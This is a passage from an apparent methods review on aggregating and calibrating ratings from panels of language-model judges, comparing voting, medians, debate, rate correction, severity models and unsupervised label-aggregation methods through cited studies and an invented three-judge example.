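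Zhao and colleagues also compared ways of combining the verdicts. They measured separability, the share of model pairs whose scores have non-overlapping confidence intervals.

| Method | Separability |
|---|---|
| Average single judge | 53.3% |
| Best single judge (Mistral Large) | 73.7% |
| Majority vote for each comparison | 73.7% |
| Average rating for each comparison | 74.7% |
| Every judge's verdict counted separately | 90.5% |

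The majority vote did exactly as well as the best single judge. Counting every verdict separately looks much better, but part of that advantage may come from how the researchers calculated the intervals. Twenty judges who read the same reply share some of their errors. If the calculation treats their verdicts as 20 independent observations, the intervals will be too narrow and the models will look easier to tell apart than they are.

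The council reduced the effect of self-preference. Twelve of the 20 judges scored themselves higher than the council did, yet removing all self-ratings left the overall ranking much the same. The council couldn't correct a flaw that affected every judge. Qwen 1.5 110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited because all 20 judges compared replies against references from a smaller Qwen model.

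The study's simulations suggest that adding judges beyond about nine, or dilemmas beyond about 50, helps little. The study is about how well a reply handles an emotional situation, and a reply can do that well while expressing little emotion.

### Votes, means and medians for scores

Three judges who answer yes or no always produce a majority, but there may be none when they score a message from 1 to 5, because all three can choose different numbers. For this reason, Verga and colleagues voted on yes/no labels but averaged scores. Another option is the median, or middle score. If yes/no labels are coded as 1 and 0 and the number of judges is odd, the median is the same as the majority vote.

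Majority voting, the median and the mean differ in how much weight they give a dissenting judge. If the scores are 2, 2 and 3, the vote and the median are both 2, and the mean is 2.3. If the third judge gives a 5, the vote and the median stay at 2 but the mean rises to 3. The mean is better if the third judge noticed something the others missed, and the median is better if that judge misread the scale. The mean is also better when the three judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, because the variance of the median's error is then about 35 per cent larger than the mean's.

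In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) tested what happens when a judge fails badly, using 13 open-weight judges and three sets of replies rated for quality. Each judge scored several qualities at once, so the researchers combined the scores using the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets. They then corrupted some of the judges' ratings by randomly setting each score to the top or bottom of the scale.

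When 30 per cent of ratings were replaced with extreme scores, a panel of three small judges had a root mean squared error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. With no ratings replaced, the geometric median's error was typically about 1 per cent higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4 per cent higher. The mean also did slightly better when ratings were replaced with unbiased noise.

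A corruption rate of 30 per cent is much higher than most of the judges' natural failure rates. On average, 0.6 per cent of their outputs were unreadable on one set of replies and 3.4 per cent on another, although the smallest judge failed on 33 per cent of the second set. Researchers can detect unreadable outputs and run the judge again. The median is more useful against failures that look like normal ratings, such as when a judge gives nearly everything full marks.

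The paper also proves that a single corrupted judge can bias the mean without limit, but the proof allows scores far outside the scale. If researchers reject such scores, one judge in three can move the mean by at most a third of the scale's range. The median may also be wrong when at least two of three judges fail on the same message, which happens on about 22 per cent of messages if each judge independently fails on 30 per cent.

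Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges for panels like theirs, because the effective number of independent judges soon levels off as more are added. They base this partly on correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores. These figures overstate the problem, because the effective number depends on the correlation between judges' errors, and accurate judges' scores will correlate simply because some replies are better than others. But the researchers also measured the correlation between judges in whether their scores were close to the reference scores. It was between 0.45 and 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent judges.

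For emotionality scores, the median is a reasonable safeguard against one erratic judge. But if the judges differ mainly in severity, the median will usually be the score of the middle judge, just as the majority vote matched B's label. The median also doesn't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

### Debate to consensus

Judges can also discuss an item before they settle on a rating. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, report that debate was more accurate than majority voting on tasks with a correct answer. They also prove that debate should be more accurate if one interpretation of the task is the true one and at least one judge's first response fits it best. Those assumptions suit a factual question but are hard to defend for "so happy to hear from you", which has more than one reasonable interpretation.

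Debate did worse when the ratings required more personal judgement. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries, scored from 1 to 5. It used two judges, one instructed to be strict and the other to be lenient. After scoring separately, each read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own, over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The table compares each method with human scores, averaged over six judge models.

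| Method | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, essays | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no assigned role | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.409 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.451 | 0.447 |

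By the end of the debate, the strict and lenient judges' scores were only 0.18 points apart on essays and 0.08 on summaries, but they matched people's scores less well than a single judge's did. They had also moved closer to the scores the strict judge gave alone than to those the lenient judge gave alone. Averaging the two judges' solo scores would have given a result about 0.33 points below the human average on both tasks. After debate, the scores were 0.59 points below it on essays and 0.45 below on summaries.

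Song and colleagues attribute most of the increase in error to the strict role, because two neutral judges did almost as well in debate as one judge alone. On essays, though, even the neutral debate lowered the rank correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, so discussion itself may have done some harm.

Compared with the judge given no role, the lenient instructions raised the summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict instructions lowered them by 0.26. The paper argues that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect, but it measures both effects from the human average, and the judge without a role already scored below that average. The lenient judge's low error may therefore come mostly from correcting a tendency to score too low, especially since it ranked the items less well.

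The same model usually filled both roles, so the second judge added little independent information. Even when the two models were different, no pair had a lower error than its better model working alone. Debate also harmed some models more than others, leaving Gemma 3 27B's error on essays almost unchanged but more than doubling GPT-4o-mini's.

Other debate designs may work better. One is ChatEval, which gives its judges different personas. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that ChatEval improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16 per cent over a single judge in tests on open-ended answers and dialogue.

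Even when debate improves the final rating, it can hide how much the judges disagreed at the start. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate is enough to erase a panel's disagreement. Researchers who use debate to rate emotionality should keep each judge's first rating, since the final ratings may not show which messages divided the panel.

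## Can calibration do better than a vote?

Calibration can do better than a vote if researchers have human labels for the chatbot they want to measure. It corrects for a judge's severity, which a vote often leaves in place. But correcting with the wrong error rates can make the ratings worse, and methods without human labels can't detect an error that all the judges share.

### Correcting a yes/no rate

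Researchers can estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of messages. If *q* is the rate the judge reports, rearranging the earlier formula for that rate gives the corrected rate, *p*:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

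The invented judges A, B and C labelled 13.6, 24.0 and 43.0 per cent of chatbot X's messages as emotional, when the true rate was 20 per cent. For C, the formula gives (0.43 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20 per cent. It also gives 20 per cent for A and B, and 30 per cent for chatbot Y with all three judges. A majority vote can't match this when the judges differ only in severity, because its labels are then the same as B's, which put X at 24.0 per cent.

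However, the formula corrects only the rate. C still flags 43 of every 100 messages from X, 24 of them wrongly, and the formula doesn't show which 24.

### When error rates change with the target

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the messages being measured. Suppose again that C comes from X's developer, and that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of X's unemotional messages but 30 per cent of other chatbots'. A researcher who measured C's error rates on other chatbots would use a specificity of 0.70 for X when the right figure is 0.90.

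| Method | X (true rate 20%) | Y (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| C's raw rate, with the family tilt | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Corrected with error rates from other targets | −4.6% | 30.0% |
| Corrected with error rates from each target | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote of A, B and C, independent errors | 19.0% | 29.5% |

The corrected rate for X is (0.27 − 0.30) / 0.65, or −4.6 per cent, which is impossible and further from the truth than the raw rate. The tilt causes much less error in the majority vote.

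A negative result is at least a warning, but researchers may hide it by rounding it up to zero. For X, this would produce a plausible-looking report that the chatbot never expresses emotion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) rounds up in this way when it corrects GPT-5.4's labels for whether two reviewers' comments are similar. The paper acknowledges that its correction assumes constant error rates across 65,704 pairs of comments, although it measured those rates on only 164 pairs.

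Real judges' error rates can vary this much between targets. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges check answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions. The table shows Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
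|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for the other target. Family preference doesn't seem to be the main cause, since Mistral Large shows nearly the same gap as Gemma 4. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both targets produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

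Fiedler recommends checking that J is large enough for a stable correction and that it doesn't differ much between targets. J is in the denominator of the formula, so a low value magnifies any mistake. Researchers should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because both can differ between targets even when J is the same. For example, if C had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90 on X, its J would be 0.65, the same as on Y. C would then report 23 per cent for X, and the correction based on Y's error rates would return −10.8 per cent.

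These questions have right answers, unlike questions about emotionality. But a judge's thresholds for hatefulness also varied with the group a comment was about, so we have little reason to expect constant error rates on subjective properties.

### How many human labels it takes

Measuring error rates separately for each target is safer, but it removes much of the correction's advantage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate. When the judge has rated a very large number of messages, the variance is approximately:

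[(1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

Here m₀ is the number of messages that people labelled unemotional, and m₁ is the number they labelled emotional. Suppose people label 200 random messages from X, 160 as unemotional and 40 as emotional. The table shows the resulting 95 per cent margins of error.

| Judge | Rate correction | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
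|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±6.0 points | ±5.5 points | ±4.1 points |
| B | ±6.4 points | ±5.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| C | ±9.0 points | ±5.5 points | ±4.7 points |

For all three judges, the researchers would do better to ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 messages that people labelled emotional. The rate correction saves labour mainly when researchers can reuse the same error rates for several targets, but that is also when a family tilt can mislead them.

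PPI++, which Fiedler also tests, makes better use of a random sample. It starts with the human rate in the sample and adjusts it by the weighted difference between the judge's rate on all the messages and its rate on the sample. Suppose people label 23 per cent of the sample emotional, and judge B flags 28 per cent of the sample but 24 per cent of all X's messages. The sample probably contains too many emotional messages, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. With the best weight for B, about 0.61, the estimate becomes 23 − 0.61 × 4, or roughly 20.5 per cent.

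PPI++ works even if the judge's error rates differ between targets, but its labelled sample must be representative of the target. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates can be biased otherwise. The rate correction works even if the labelled sample contains too many emotional messages, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the target. It therefore suits studies that deliberately over-sample rare behaviours, as AnthroBench did.

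Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide when a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 flags 30 per cent of items. This case is favourable because the corrected rate is exactly zero and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which makes the interval narrower.

The rate of personhood claims is harder to estimate because such claims are rare. Suppose 3 per cent of messages claim sentience and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge flags 5.3 per cent of messages, and the formula recovers the true 3 per cent. But if the specificity is estimated at 0.96 or 0.98, the formula gives 1.7 or 4.2 per cent. Most of the labels should therefore go to messages without the behaviour, because a small error in the specificity estimated from them changes the result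 so much.

No correction formula can help if the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations with transaction-handling agents. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect rate was zero or less whatever specificity the researchers assumed. Correction would fail in the same way for a judge that has never labelled a message as a claim of sentience.

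### Calibrating scores

Numerical scores need a mapping from the judge's scale to people's scale. The simplest adds a constant so that the two averages match. A linear mapping also matches the spread:

new score = human mean + (human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

Suppose a judge's emotionality scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while people's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge gives a message 2.5, adding a constant turns this into 3.5 and the linear mapping turns it into 4. A rank-based, or equipercentile, mapping gives the message the human score with the same rank. If the judge scored the message higher than 80 per cent of the others, its new score is the one that exceeds 80 per cent of people's scores.

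Sunkavalli tested all three on Portuguese exam essays, using people's scores on 100 essays to calibrate each judge. The average error on other essays, measured as root mean squared error on the 1,000-point scale, was:

| Mapping | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| Constant added | 160 points |
| Linear | 154 points |
| Rank-based | 178 points |

The rank-based mapping is the most flexible but did worse than the simpler ones, because it fitted noise in the 100 essays. Adding a constant brought the error down to 167 points even when only ten essays were used to fit it. But none of the mappings came close to removing the error, because they correct a judge's overall bias and not its errors on individual texts. If a judge ranks a cold message above a warm one, none of these mappings will reverse that order.

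The errors that remain after calibration are a serious problem for decisions about single items. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly passed or failed 57 per cent of the essays. Adding a constant to its scores reduced this to 26 per cent.

A constant correction is also wrong if a judge's severity changes along the scale. In two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. Correcting a judge of emotionality that overrates cold messages and underrates warm ones would require at least a linear mapping.

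A mapping also applies only to the version of the judge that researchers calibrated. A 133-point drop followed the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, and recalibrating the new version with 100 essays eliminated it on average. Researchers can detect such a change by having both versions rate the same small set of items. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100.

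### Severity models

A severity model estimates how strict each judge is at the same time as it estimates what each message is like. Educational researchers use the many-facet Rasch model for this. For emotionality, it would be:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θ is the emotionality of message *n*, δ is how hard it is for a message to score highly on question *i*, α is the severity of judge *j*, and τ is the extra difficulty of moving from one score to the next.

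On a yes/no question with δ and τ set to zero, judges with severities of −1, 0 and 1 say yes to a borderline message (θ = 0) with probabilities of 73, 50 and 27 per cent. For a plainly emotional message (θ = 3), the probabilities are 98, 95 and 88 per cent. Severity therefore matters most on borderline messages, which is more realistic than subtracting the same number of points from every score. The model can also handle a panel in which different judges rated different messages, as happens when researchers exclude same-family judges, provided that enough ratings overlap.

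Researchers have recently begun fitting this model to ratings from language-model judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people's and models' ratings of summaries. *Rating the Raters* tests whether the scale can be set from the ratings of the nine hate-speech judges alone. The resulting scale ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but it spaced the questions differently, especially the most severe ones.

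The model also showed that the judges weren't using some of the answer scales properly. On the question about violence, the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer didn't consistently indicate a more violent comment. The judges still agreed well on that question, with an alpha of 0.76, so the problem wouldn't have been visible from agreement alone.

Without human ratings, this model, like the earlier model of scores, measures a judge's severity only relative to the rest of the panel. *Rating the Raters* therefore also fits a version that holds the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale and estimates only the judges' severity and thresholds.

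The basic model also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every target. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this assumption may be unrealistic, and that the common assumption that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order of the items may be too. Researchers can relax the first assumption by adding a judge-by-target term.

### Correcting judges that are too agreeable

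The most direct comparison of voting and calibration comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had also labelled all the feedback written by six of the models.

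The judges typically labelled more than 96 per cent of valid feedback correctly, but less than 25 per cent of invalid feedback. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the difference it measures between two models' rates of valid feedback is about a fifth of the true difference. For example, if 93 per cent of one model's feedback is valid and 86.5 per cent of another's, the judge would rate 94.5 and 93.2 per cent as valid.

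The table shows the error in the estimated share of valid feedback, in percentage points.

| Method | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing outputs | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human-labelled sets | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

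The majority vote's error of 14.8 points makes voting look less accurate than it is. Feedback needed eight "valid" votes to count as valid, so a missing label counted as a vote against. At first, 9.7 per cent of the judges' labels were missing, often because a judge had misquoted the feedback or used the wrong format. Matching more of these outputs to the right feedback cut the share of missing labels to 3.5 per cent and the error to 4.8 points.

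The minority veto counts feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This makes sense when judges rarely reject anything, since each rejection is then more informative than an approval. But the veto caught only 30.9 per cent of invalid feedback. Its estimate of how much feedback was invalid was accurate because its errors nearly cancelled. In every 100 pieces of feedback, about 7.5 were invalid, and the veto wrongly accepted about 5.2 of these while wrongly rejecting about 4.2 valid pieces. The veto would still be a poor way to decide whether a particular piece of feedback was valid.

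Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto isn't label-free. The right threshold, and even its direction, depends on how the judges err. For the invented chatbot X, counting a message as emotional whenever any of A, B and C flags it would give a rate of 50.5 per cent if their errors were independent, compared with 20.9 per cent for the majority.

The regression estimates each model's true rate together with each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It fits these values to the 196 reported rates (14 judges rating 14 models) and penalises estimates that depart from the human labels. With one labelled set, it did about as well as the veto, and with more it did better.

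Calibration needs human labels because the judges' reported rates alone can't determine the true ones. In the invented example, true rates of 20 and 30 per cent for chatbots X and Y fit all six reported rates. But 15 and 25 per cent fit just as well if judges A, B and C have sensitivities of 0.63, 0.84 and 0.98 and specificities of 0.95, 0.87 and 0.67. Human labels for even one chatbot help to rule out the wrong pair of rates.

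The gap between 1.2 and 2.8 is probably smaller than it looks, because the regression's 1.2 is an average, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error across all six labelled sets. The regression was calibrated on five sets and tested on the remaining one, so each "maximum" was a single error, and the paper averaged these errors over the possible choices of test set. The regression also needed complete human labels for five models, and labelling the five sets that the researchers added took about 200 hours.

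The method assumes that a judge errs at similar rates on every model's output, which seems to have held well enough here. The validity of code feedback is fairly objective, and Jain and colleagues leave to future work the tasks on which human raters disagree. Judges of emotionality may also err in the opposite direction, as judges of hate speech did when they found hatefulness more readily than people did.

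### Estimating error rates without labels

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, alternates between two steps:

1. Start with a provisional label for every message, such as the majority vote. Treat these labels as true and calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share of messages that are emotional.
2. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each message is emotional. Return to the first step with the new probabilities, and stop when the answers no longer change.

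In the second step, the odds that a message is emotional start at p / (1 − p). Each yes multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each no multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Judge A has few false positives, so a yes from A multiplies the odds by 30, while a yes from C multiplies them by only 3.2.

Suppose A and C flag one of X's messages and B doesn't. The odds that the message is emotional are 0.25 × 30 × 0.22 × 3.2, or about 5.3 to 1, which is a probability of 84 per cent. For these three judges, the most probable label always matches the majority vote. Averaging the probabilities still improves the estimate of X's rate, giving the correct 20 per cent instead of the vote's 20.9 per cent.

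Multiplying the odds is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose researchers add two judges that always give the same label as C, the least accurate judge on X. The majority vote of the five is then always C's label, so the first step measures every judge against C. C and its copies appear perfect, while A appears to recognise only 28 per cent of emotional messages and B only 41 per cent, when the true figures are 60 and 80. The second step therefore treats C's labels as certain, and the method settles on C's rate of 43.0 per cent for X.

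Real judges are rarely exact copies of one another, and the method made little difference to Kohli's panel of nine. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found the method more accurate than a majority vote on comments that might be toxic (73.5 against 69.1 per cent) but much less accurate on two sets of paired replies (about 55 against 70 per cent). Without human labels, a researcher could not reliably tell whether the method would do better than a vote on their own dataset.

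### Modelling how judges depend on each other

One remedy is to estimate how the judges' labels depend on each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence one another. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge *j* says yes and 0 when it says no, the probability of a set of labels, given the true label, is proportional to:

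exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ), with the second sum taken over pairs of judges

The model uses *h* for each judge's own tendency to answer yes and *W* for the tendency of two judges to answer yes together. If *W* is large between C and its copies, the model can count their agreement as little more than one vote. In the simpler version, *W* is the same for emotional and unemotional messages, and the result is a weighted vote. In the fuller version, *W* can differ between them, so the pattern of agreement among judges also provides evidence about the true label.

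The researchers tested six judges on three tasks, estimating the models without using the true labels.

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Ising model, same dependence | Ising model, differing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

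The toxicity test is the closest to emotionality. The researchers sampled comments evenly across four levels of human agreement and treated the label chosen by at least half the human raters as correct. The ten-point gain over the plain vote is large, and the sample included many comments that divided people.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that methods which assume judges err independently can keep making errors however many judges researchers add, even if each judge is better than chance. In the proof, when an item has the property, nearly all judges lean the same way, usually towards yes but sometimes towards no. When an item lacks it, they lean towards no, but less strongly. A method that accounts for this pattern can treat a very strong "no" majority as evidence for yes, while one that assumes independent errors treats it as evidence for no.

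The proof assumes that the true pattern of dependence is known, though, and doesn't show that a researcher could learn it from unlabelled ratings. In practice, researchers using the model have to assume that dependence between pairs of judges describes the pattern well enough, and that the model can identify which group of similar items has the property. If the judges always flag polite formulas together, their ratings alone don't show whether the formulas are emotional.

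CARE is designed to separate the quality that researchers want to measure from other features that influence many judges, such as length. For numerical scores, it calculates how each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges. It then splits these relationships into direct links between judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It treats the strongest factor as quality and gives more weight in the final score to the judges that follow it most closely. A second version, for labels and preferences, uses patterns among three groups of judges.

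With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE had lower errors than voting or averaging on all six sets of numerical scores. Its largest reported improvement was 26.8 per cent over a majority vote, which suits numerical scores poorly. The improvement over a simple average on the same data was about 9 per cent. CARE's version for labels was more accurate than a majority vote on all six of its datasets. When choosing the better summary, it was 81.4 per cent accurate, compared with 60.0 per cent for the vote.

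CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues found some support for this in ratings of peer reviews, where one of the weaker factors correlated with length at 0.49. But if a panel's emotionality scores depended more on length or stock phrases than on expressed feeling, CARE would treat the wrong factor as emotionality and give the most weight to the judges most affected by it. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor when this assumption is in doubt.

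### Pulling judges towards consensus

Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (UDA) adjusts the ratings of judges that depart from the rest of the panel. It uses Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players. When a judge prefers one chatbot's reply, that chatbot gains points and the other loses them, and the change is bigger when the result is surprising. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to adjust the size of each change and soften the judge's verdict. The network compares the two replies with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which may reveal that the judge prefers its own style. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the panel's average.

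On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the typical spread between ten judges' ratings by 63.4 per cent and raised the average judge's correlation with the human labels from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a researcher who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge once the network has been trained.

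Agreement among judges is a risky goal, because it can rise while agreement with people falls. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the spread between judges fell even further, by 66.2 per cent, but the correlation with people dropped to 0.510, lower than before any adjustment.

UDA assumes that the judges' biases mostly cancel, so that the average is closer to the truth than a typical judge. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, moving judges towards their average can't increase the total size of their biases. But if every judge rates a chatbot 50 points too high, the average is also 50 points too high and the adjustment changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. The method could also suppress a judge that is right to disagree, such as the only one that counts "something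 like curiosity" as a claim to have feelings.

### Errors that every judge shares

Suppose a panel unanimously flags 200 of 1,000 messages as emotional, and 50 of those are polite formulas that readers don't consider emotional. The panel's labels would be the same if readers did consider them emotional. Dawid–Skene, the Ising model and CARE use only the judges' ratings, so they give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one. UDA also uses the text of the replies, but it learns from the panel's consensus, so nothing in its training pushes it away from that consensus.

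Shared errors aren't rare. In the study of programming feedback, all 14 judges missed the same invalid items, more than a quarter of the total, so no vote or veto could have caught them. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the judges also agreed with one another far more closely than with people.

Only outside evidence can reveal an error that all the judges share, and for emotionality that means human labels. Having people label only the messages that divide the panel could save money, but it would leave the unanimous labels unchecked. If 5 per cent of the unanimous labels are wrong, a random sample of 59 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Estimating how common the errors are takes a larger sample.

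### What the correction aims at

All these methods treat some set of labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels or that researchers have already settled any disagreements by a fixed rule. For emotionality, the choice of rule can change both the true rate and which judge looks best.

Suppose 20 per cent of X's messages are plainly emotional and another 15 per cent are formulas such as "so happy to hear from you". Most readers in the general public call the formulas unemotional, while most users of a companion app call them emotional. The true rate is 20 per cent by the first group's majority and 35 per cent by the second's. If A never flags the formulas and C always does, their accuracy changes as follows:

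| Judge | Sensitivity, public | Specificity, public | Sensitivity, app users | Specificity, app users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Neither judge has changed any labels. By the public's standard, C raises far too many false alarms, but by the app users' standard, A misses two-thirds of the emotional messages. The rate correction would give 20 per cent for both judges with error rates based on the public's standard, and 35 per cent with error rates based on the app users' standard. Each figure is correct for the standard used.

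The majority rating among general readers is a reasonable standard for how a chatbot comes across to the public, but when the majority is narrow, a judge can be marked wrong for a reading that many people share. If a study concerns a particular group, such as people who use a chatbot for emotional support, that group's ratings are a better standard. Researchers then need enough raters from the group and shouldn't assume that the calibration applies to anyone else.

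A written definition suits claims of personhood better, because researchers can specify what counts. They might count any statement that the chatbot had a childhood, but not statements made by a character in a story. Trained raters can then apply the definition even if their own impressions differ. The judges must receive the same definition, or calibration will treat a difference in instructions, like the one in AnthroBench, as an error by the judge.

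## When is disagreement itself worth reporting?

Disagreement among judges is worth reporting when the definition of the behaviour is unclear or when people would also read the message being rated differently. Many disagreements arise only because some judges are stricter than others or make mistakes. Counting the disagreements doesn't reveal their causes, so researchers need to find out why the judges disagreed before reporting it as a finding.

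### Why panels split

Suppose two judges label "I was so happy to hear from you" emotional and a third doesn't. There are several possible explanations, and each needs a different test. The rubric may not specify whether polite formulas count. People may read the sentence differently even with a clear rubric. Or the third judge may have an unusual standard, either for every message or for polite formulas in particular.

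| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is unclear | Rewrite the rubric to settle the point and have the judges rate the message again | The judges now agree |
| People read the message differently | Have about ten people rate it with the same rubric | A sizeable minority dissents |
| One judge has an unusual standard | Remove differences in severity and see who still dissents | The split disappears, or the same judge dissents on every message of this kind |

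It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Repeating the ratings shows whether the split was noise. To remove differences in severity, researchers can take each judge's average difference from the panel and subtract it from that judge's scores. For yes/no labels, they can ask for scores instead and set each judge's cut-off so that every judge flags the same share of messages.

The human test needs more raters than most studies use. Three raters will split 27 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of readers would dissent, and 75 per cent of the time if readers are evenly divided. Ten raters separate these cases much better, because a minority of three or more appears 7 per cent of the time in the first case and 89 per cent of the time in the second.

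An unclear rubric can cause disagreement among people as well as model judges. If people agree once they have the rewritten rubric, the original definition caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the message has more than one reasonable reading.

### Splits without ambiguity

In the invented example, every one of chatbot X's messages is either emotional or not. Yet the panel splits often, even without any family preference. If the errors of judges A, B and C are independent, all three give the same label to 46 per cent of the emotional messages and 62 per cent of the unemotional ones. Since 20 per cent of X's messages are emotional, the share that splits the panel is:

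0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.38 = 0.41

The judges disagree on 41 per cent of the messages, although none is ambiguous. In more than half of these cases, only C's rating is yes, which suggests that C is lenient. If the judges differed only in severity, they would still disagree on 29 per cent of the messages, and matching their cut-offs would remove every disagreement.

If a researcher published the 41 per cent as a measure of how ambiguous X's messages are, they would be wrong about every message.

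### A stress test of model specifications

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for treating disagreement as a signal. They looked for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote user requests that set the values in each pair against each other, along with versions slanted towards one side. In one request, a user asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. The final collection had more than 410,000 requests.

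Zhang and colleagues had twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answer requests that each involved two values. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. Zhang and colleagues scored the twelve answers on both scales and used the larger standard deviation to measure disagreement. In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

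They then checked whether these requests exposed faults in OpenAI's specification. Five OpenAI models were meant to follow it, so large differences between their answers could mean that the specification left too much open to interpretation. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and labelled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

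All five models failed on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1 per cent of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7 per cent at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7 per cent at the highest. When five quite different answers all fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. In some cases, helping the user would break a safety restriction, while refusing would break the instruction to assume good intentions.

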